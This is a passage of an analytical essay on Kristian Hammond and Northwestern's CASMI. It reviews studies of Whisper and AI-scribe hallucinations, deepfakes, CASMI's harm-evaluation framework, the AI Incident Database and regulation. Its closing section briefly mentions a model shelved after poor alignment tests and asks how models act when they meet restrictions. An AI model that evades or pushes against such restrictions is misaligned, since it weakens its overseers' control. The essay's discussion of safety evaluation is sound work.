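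The results of 2026 refute the claim on any ordinary meaning of "reasoning". In May, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse". In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even before the last two results, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had accepted that models had resolved "long-standing, interesting open questions". In the abstract of his September talk, *Working with LLMs to do high quality math*, Litt (2026)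 added that the goal is good mathematics, not more papers. That is a fair worry, but it is different from Hammond's.

The ARC-AGI-3 test is also relevant to the claim, because players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, which is still far too high for a program that only imitates familiar text.

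These models still write one piece of text at a time, so Hammond's description of the mechanism is still correct, but he was wrong to think that it ruled out reasoning. To predict the next line of a proof nobody has written, a model needs some way of finding the proof. Hammond could reply that human thought involves more than getting results, and he does call what AI does "sophisticated mimicry". But that reply is hard to reconcile with the view tra38 found in Hammond's 2015 book, that an AI need only behave intelligently.

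His explanation of factual errors holds up much better. Once a week Hammond asks ChatGPT for a biography of his father, Philip, an archaeologist who spent decades on digs in the Middle East. Sometimes the Philip it describes resembles Indiana Jones, and at other times he is a tech entrepreneur whose son followed in his footsteps. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, but no such program exists for biographies, and reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never had. Better reasoning can help a model detect that a fact is missing and look it up. Hammond agrees that chatbots have "greatly improved" and attributes this to their consulting Wikipedia.

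### Invented words in medical records

Medicine is the best place to test his account because researchers have counted the errors there. Hammond's *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them* (2024) discusses hospitals that use OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe consultations. He wrote that Whisper can mishear a word, and that it can fill a silence with a guess based on what came before. Doctors are supposed to catch the errors, but he expected them to check less carefully as they got used to the system. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper had invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics". It also reported that hospitals were using such models even though OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts".

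Whisper guesses because it predicts each piece of a transcript from both the recording and the words so far. When the recording goes quiet, it relies almost entirely on those words.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Careless Whisper* (2024). They took 13,140 clips, averaging 10 seconds, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then compared the transcripts, because invented text tended to change between runs. In one clip the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript adds a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second adds instructions for an egg wash.

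They confirmed by hand that 187 clips, or 1.4 percent, contained invented passages. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses invented text that was the same both times. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim to authority. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he "killed a number of people".

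The rate was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent for the others. Silence made up 41 percent of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15 percent of the other recordings, which fits Hammond's explanation. But clips with inventions had only slightly more silence than clips without them (29 percent against 26), so silence can't be the whole cause.

When the researchers ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Luck can't explain much of that fall, because 312 of the 374 earlier transcripts of those clips had contained some. Five rival companies' systems invented nothing on the same clips. The researchers had picked those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the rivals may still invent text on others. The result does support one of Hammond's remedies, having several systems check each other. When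 they disagree, for example because only one transcript mentions a killing, someone should listen to the recording.

Whisper does much worse on recordings with no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Barański and colleagues that a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.88 percent for the same version on a different set of sounds. They cut this to 27.33 percent by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 percent from another change to the model. These results count against Hammond's advice to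 supply better facts and leave the model alone, because recordings without speech are already accurate data and Whisper still invents text for them.

The defect can also spread. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts.

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note. The scribe must also interpret the conversation, so a perfect transcript isn't enough. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes and recorded 618 findings of error. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one from a mock consultation, in which the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace. The scribe wrote that the clinician had applied the splint. A second transcription system wouldn't have caught this, because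 it would have transcribed the same words.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own consultations. They found hallucinations in 11.5 percent of the drafts and errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3 percent. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Omissions were more common, at 18 percent. Hammond says little about omissions in his essay, though they may be harder to catch because the doctor has to remember what is missing.

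Counting errors per sentence makes the problem look smaller than counting them per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. At that rate, if errors fell at random, a ten-sentence note would have about a 14 percent chance of containing one, which is not far from the Davis figure.

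Hammond's prediction that checking will fade has only partial support. At Davis, doctors left 15 percent of a sample of 960 notes unedited, but many drafts had nothing wrong with them. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a more direct test, a trial in a children's emergency department. Doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions that the model had made, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. These doctors were paying attention, but they missed the errors that looked plausible. Printing the original abbreviation beside the expansion would probably help more than reminding doctors to be careful, and it would give them the sort of "substantive role" Hammond wants human checkers to have.

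None of the 117 final records in that trial contained a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial of two scribes that found some relief from burnout along with clinically significant inaccuracies. Hammond's case for better checks is strong, but these figures don't support banning scribes, and he doesn't propose a ban. Regulation has lagged behind their use. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 27 were in use in England and that none was regulated as a medical device.

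### Police reports, deepfakes and friendly chatbots

Some police departments use AI to turn the sound from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Hammond worries that a model trained on old reports will learn their biases. If officers described one group as aggressive more often than another, the model will be more likely to use that word for the group in new reports. A general-purpose model may have been trained on few police reports, in which case invented details could be a greater danger than bias. Whisper's addition to the umbrella story, for example, would be serious in a criminal file.

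The harm comes from how others use the report. Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident and that it affects pretrial detention and plea bargains. Comparing the report with the recording could expose an error, but a defendant may accept a plea before anyone does this.

With deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, the falsehood is usually deliberate. When OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, Hammond told CNN that the "clarity of truth" people thought they had with photography and video "is gone", according to CASMI's news list. Voters may believe fakes, and may also stop believing real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. He could make this claim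 without a deepfake because the public knew that deepfakes exist. It is much harder to show that either effect has changed an election result. Hammond also wrote about school students who made pornographic deepfakes of their classmates. That harm is plainer because it doesn't depend on anyone being fooled.

Chatbots can mislead voters even without fake images. That same August, Hammond discussed a letter from five secretaries of state (the officials who oversee elections in most US states) urging Elon Musk to fix his chatbot Grok so that voters would get accurate information.

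In "Trust is Not a Marketing Issue" (June 2024), Hammond warned about companies that market AI systems as friendly and cute. A chatbot's warm manner can lead people to trust its facts, confide in it or rely on it for company, but warmth is not evidence of accuracy. Hammond has some experience of this appeal, having built a conversational avatar called Elizabeth with his students.

His account of likely text is also relevant to whether chatbots are sentient (able to feel). People have often written "I feel lonely", so a model trained on their writing could produce the sentence whether or not it felt anything. The sentence is therefore poor evidence of sentience, though this doesn't prove that no machine could be sentient.

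### Losing the ability to reason

Hammond told Morris that the "worst thing imaginable" would be for people to lose the ability to reason because answers come so easily. He considers this worse than bias, which he thinks no system can entirely avoid. Better models could make the harm worse. If the search engine had been right about the eclipse, Hammond would have had no reason to question it, and after a hundred right answers he might not have questioned the wrong one.

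His remedy is to build systems that act as partners in thinking. They would ask the user questions and, on complicated issues, present several viewpoints for the user to weigh. He compares this to his job as a professor, which is to teach students to break a problem down rather than simply answer their questions.

A Stanford review of research on AI in education, which Education Week reported in November 2026, covered 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them. This supports Hammond's view that design matters, since similar technology had different effects depending on what it did for the student. But neither use helped consistently, so building an AI to teach doesn't guarantee that students will learn.

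There is less evidence for his larger fear. A student who learns less algebra with a chatbot hasn't necessarily become worse at reasoning, and a decline in adults' reasoning might take years to appear. To detect it, researchers would need to follow people such as financial analysts for a long time and test them without the software. Offering a choice of viewpoints also differs from offering explanations and practice, and it helps little when a question has one right answer. Hammond acknowledges that it depends on the question. When a question is contested, the system still has to select which viewpoints to include, and the most likely ones may be those people have repeated most often.

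Adults would also have to want such a system. A teacher can require students to use an AI that asks questions back, but an analyst with a report due in an hour will probably prefer one that writes the report.

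## How CASMI studies the harms of AI

CASMI exists to study the present harms that Hammond wants people to take more seriously. He told Northwestern Now that its researchers look for harm to individuals, groups and society, work out where in a system the harm began, and write best practices for avoiding it.

CASMI grew out of a partnership that Northwestern began in 2020 with Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested products for safety since the 1890s. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Making AI Safety a Priority*, Underwriters Laboratories committed $7 million over three years when the two institutions set up the center in 2022. Northwestern and the company's Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) lead it jointly. Hammond said he wanted to "go beyond platitudes" and establish what safety means for systems in use.

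Much of the money goes to researchers elsewhere. The first projects began in spring 2022 at six universities, and in February 2023 CASMI announced $2.2 million for eight more at seven institutions, according to its *News* page. CASMI's *Projects* page lists work on road safety, stress in pregnancy and designs that manipulate consumers. One team tracked the eye movements of 11 people with disabilities and concluded that gaze could probably make assistive devices smoother to control. Another found that a common technique for making models more accurate is likely to make them less fair to historically disadvantaged groups.

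The original commitment ran until about 2025. In June 2026 CASMI still named UL Research Institutes, DSRI's parent organization, as its sponsor, but gave no amount. DSRI is still running, and in November 2026 UL Research Institutes announced Kevin Dixon as DSRI's new executive director.

### The evaluation framework

In *Separating facts and evaluation*, Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues (2022) set out the method that guides the center's work. They complain that most codes of AI ethics promote fairness and transparency without specifying what a developer should do. Studies of single systems are more precise, but their lessons are hard to apply elsewhere. They therefore judge a system by the standards of its domain, meaning the field that uses it, such as medicine or journalism.

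Evaluators collect facts about the system before judging it. They ask where the data came from, how developers cleaned and combined them, and who is missing from them. They then ask how developers chose the algorithm and the features it uses, how they tested it, and how often they retrain it. Finally, they ask what the system gives its users, what skills those users have, and whether they are likely to trust it too much.

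Once they have those facts, the evaluators ask how they affect the domain's goals and values. A goal is an outcome that people in the field hope to achieve, and a value limits how they may pursue it. A teacher's goal may be to interest students in her subject, but if she values honesty, she won't lie to them to do it. To find the goals, the evaluators ask practitioners why they chose the field and what they praise at award ceremonies. They also use professional codes to help identify the values.

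An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A university buys a program that predicts which new students will drop out. The program was built on ten years of data about students who came straight from school, so it may do badly with older students. Its developers included home postcodes among the features. In a test on 1,000 students, of whom 100 dropped out, it flagged 150 students, but only 75 of them dropped out, so half its flags were wrong. An adviser sees a red mark beside a student's name, with no reason given, and has ten minutes to act on it.

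If the adviser offers flagged students free tutoring, the 75 false alarms waste some tutors' time and probably do little harm. If she steers them out of engineering, 75 students who would have stayed may lose the career they wanted. That would also violate one of the values of education listed by participants in a workshop on the framework, "giving students second chances." The framework's main strength is that it accounts for this difference, which a test of the program alone would miss because the data and the algorithm are the same in both cases.

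Its results depend heavily on choosing the right domain, as the example of COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it overestimated the risk for Black people and underestimated it for white people, though other researchers dispute the analysis. Jenkins and colleagues ask what would be wrong with COMPAS if its predictions were perfect. They answer that parole is meant to return prisoners to society, and that the score draws the parole board's attention to prediction instead. But ProPublica's cases came from Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. A perfect score would be much easier to defend there, because the purpose of that decision is not rehabilitation, and one of its main considerations is whether the defendant will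 commit a crime before the trial.

The framework also lacks a way to settle conflicts between values. In November 2020, 52 researchers and practitioners tried it in an online workshop, and trade-offs were a major hurdle. If the university can afford tutoring for only 100 of the 150 flagged students, for example, the framework helps staff see that they are weighing fairness against efficiency, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The authors admit this, and also that the brief workshops reached no consensus on each domain's goals and values. In January 2023 CASMI announced a Human Impact Scorecard for assessing a system's effect on well-being. A score makes systems easier to compare, but someone must still decide how much weight each value gets.

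Participants worried most about money, since companies often adopt machine learning to increase profits. The authors reply that profit can't be the goal of a domain because it doesn't distinguish one domain from another. They would allow it as a value, though, and say this would make an unprofitable application unacceptable. This is a large concession because a company could use it to reject any safeguard that made its product unprofitable, even though the authors want the framework to be a counterweight to the pursuit of profit.

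They were also writing before ChatGPT was released. A general chatbot may both give medical advice and mark essays, so it has no single domain. Evaluators can still examine each important use separately, but that takes longer, and people keep finding new uses.

### Measuring safety with the people affected

In July 2023, CASMI brought together 32 scholars from universities, industry and government for a workshop on sociotechnical measurement, which means testing a system together with the people and institutions that use it. According to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Sponsors Workshop on Measuring Safety in AI*, participants emphasized that the people a system affects should help to build a culture of safety. Jill Crisman, then DSRI's director, said that "we desperately need automated measures" of things like bias and manipulation. These aims can conflict, because an automated test is easy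 to repeat but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a good result.

A tool that CASMI described in April 2024 lets a community make that decision. It is almost certainly Wikibench, by Tzu-Sheng Kuo, Kenneth Holstein, whom CASMI funds, and others. Wikipedia uses AI to flag edits that may damage an article. To test such a program, developers need correctly labeled examples, and outsiders usually supply the labels. Wikibench lets Wikipedia's own editors choose the examples, label them and discuss the ones they disagree about. In a field study, the resulting data recorded where editors agreed, where they disagreed and how sure they were. Editors also used Wikibench to refine the label definitions.

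This is better than asking outsiders what damages Wikipedia. It works partly because Wikipedia's editors already have shared rules and are used to arguing in public. Most patients whose doctors use the same AI scribe will never meet, and they have no shared rules or habit of public debate.

Hammond's 2024 essays are similarly critical of standard tests. In "Testing Large Language Models", published in July, he argued that using benchmarks to judge AI tools seems flawed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. The score may be unreliable because the model saw the questions in training, or because the result depends on how the testers set up the model, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Benchmarks can still show rapid progress when their exact scores are doubtful, but they are much less useful for predicting whether an adviser will misuse a red mark.

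Hammond welcomed a program meant to fill that gap as a "new dawn" in the title of a May 2024 essay. The program, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement standards. NIST planned to test AI models, try to make them misbehave, and run trials in which people use them under realistic conditions. That month Hammond also proposed a "suite of approaches" to uncover possible harm. Using several methods makes sense because each can find problems that others miss. A laboratory test could measure the dropout program's error rate, but the university would have to watch advisers at work to learn how they respond to its flags.

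### What the AI Incident Database can show

CASMI also supports efforts to learn from past harm. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began in 2018, collects reports of such harm so that developers can avoid repeating it. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* names CASMI as a partner in the organization that runs the database. Hammond is one of the database's three voting board members and is developing a project based on case studies of incidents, according to its *About* page. DSRI provides "substantial support", including engineers who maintain the site.

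Anyone can submit a link to a news story or a fuller account. Submissions join a queue, and an editor decides whether each one describes a new incident or adds a report to an existing one. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors don't have to prove an allegation before recording it. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights counted as a near harm. If a danger has not yet caused harm, the editors file it separately as an "issue".

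The database held about 400 incidents in March 2023 and more than 750 by early 2025. The rise could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors are finding more stories. Much of it may reflect the work of one editor, Daniel Atherton, who had contributed 902 new incidents by July 2026, while the next named contributor had 93.

The records cannot show how often a harm occurs, because nobody knows how many times people used the system without trouble. Suppose the database has 40 incidents for one chatbot and 10 for another, but the first has 100 times as many users. Per user, the second has 25 times as many reported incidents. Even that comparison would be unreliable, since reporters may pay more attention to the more famous chatbot. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note recent criticism that relying on the media limits what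 people can learn from the database about how organizations deploy systems.

Counting AI incidents is hard even when the facts are well known. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this was one incident or a separate one for each family. They also point out that editors often cannot tell whether a harm would have happened without the AI.

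Hammond's recipe program, CHEF, could trace its failures to their causes because he had given it the causal rules. But an editor working from a newspaper article usually can't find out why a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

Companies could often supply the missing causes but have good reason not to. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says a company's written record of harms may be used as evidence in a lawsuit. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, when about 2,000 similar cases were pending. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make each company's products safer, but its competitors would not learn from its mistakes.

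The database also needs money. It had over 400,000 users in 2025, and hosting costs have risen. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) sought sponsors among firms that help others manage AI risk and comply with the law, and offered them "direct input" into the database's development. Those firms know the subject well, but they sell more when AI looks dangerous, so the editors will need to keep control of what counts as an incident.

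Researchers can ask more precise questions with a specialized database. Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University created the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which won CASMI's first paper award in January 2024. It collects politically important fakes, including crude ones made without AI. Researchers label each fake using categories from political science and studies of misinformation, so users can compare, for example, fakes of different politicians. The database can show which kinds of fake are circulating, but measuring their effect on voters would take a different study, such as an experiment that shows a fake to only some participants.

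### Hammond on regulation

In 2014 Hammond thought it absurd to regulate machines that did not exist. Since CASMI opened, he has tried to help legislators understand existing AI. In February 2024 he and his Northwestern colleague Dan Linna briefed members of two Illinois House committees, on cybersecurity and civil law. He said that people who make regulations need to understand "the reality of what they're regulating", according to Northwestern Engineering's *Engaging with Lawmakers, Business Leaders to Promote AI Safety* (2024). He also wanted businesses and consumers to understand the harms of AI, and briefed the Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce the next month.

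That May he joined a panel, covered by the magazine Behavioral Scientist, on what behavioral science can contribute to AI regulation. The subject suits his framework because a law that requires a person to check an AI's decision offers little protection if people stop checking carefully. Behavioral scientists can test whether that happens.

He has been positive but cautious about particular measures. In July 2023 he called the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, a "step forward in trying to wrangle" AI. He said President Biden's executive order that October was about "how we can improve things". In an August 2024 essay, he called the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make online platforms protect children better, a step forward, "but with caution". He also wrote about a Pennsylvania proposal to label AI-generated content, a bill by Adam Schiff to make companies disclose the copyrighted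 work they use in training, and a bipartisan plan for large-scale AI funding.

The AI Act and the children's safety bill both fit Hammond's way of thinking about harm. The AI Act put stricter duties on systems used in areas like hiring and credit, and the bill concerned a particular group of users. The frontier bills of 2026 focus more on what the most capable models can do, and we can't tell from his support for the earlier measures whether he would back these bills.

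### Dangers that appear before release

A center that studies the harms of systems in use may learn too late about a danger that first appears in an unreleased model. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users when OpenAI shelved it after poor alignment tests. A database that relies mostly on public reports will include such a model only if its developer or a journalist reveals the problem. If the first serious failure were also irreversible, it would be too late to apply anything learned from it.

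Defenders of CASMI's approach can point to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to a model's capability. Many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. This is a strong reason not to ignore those systems, but it is weak evidence about the most advanced models, because the record consists mainly of harms from released systems and can't show what unreleased ones might do.

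Testing before release also has gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that audits may not prevent every incident and that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly after release. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who spoke at CASMI's launch in April 2022, said that laboratory tests were no longer enough, according to Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion*. She suggested letting the public try to break demonstration versions before formal release. That is a good idea for a shopping assistant, but letting the public try a model that can break into computers would create the danger being tested for.

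The best reply to the objection is that evaluators can use the framework before an incident happens. CASMI's *Research Roadmap*, which lists about 200 open research questions, says that evaluators should use the framework both before and after deployment. An unreleased model also has data, an algorithm and users, even if the users are all employees. Evaluators could ask which websites it can reach, who monitors it, and what it does when it encounters a restriction. If they had asked Anthropic the first question before its 2026 evaluations, they would have learned that its models had live internet access, which the company later cut off.

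Learning what a model does when it reaches a restriction is harder, because its developers may not know. The answer has to come from experiments on the model, which outside researchers can run only if the company gives them access.
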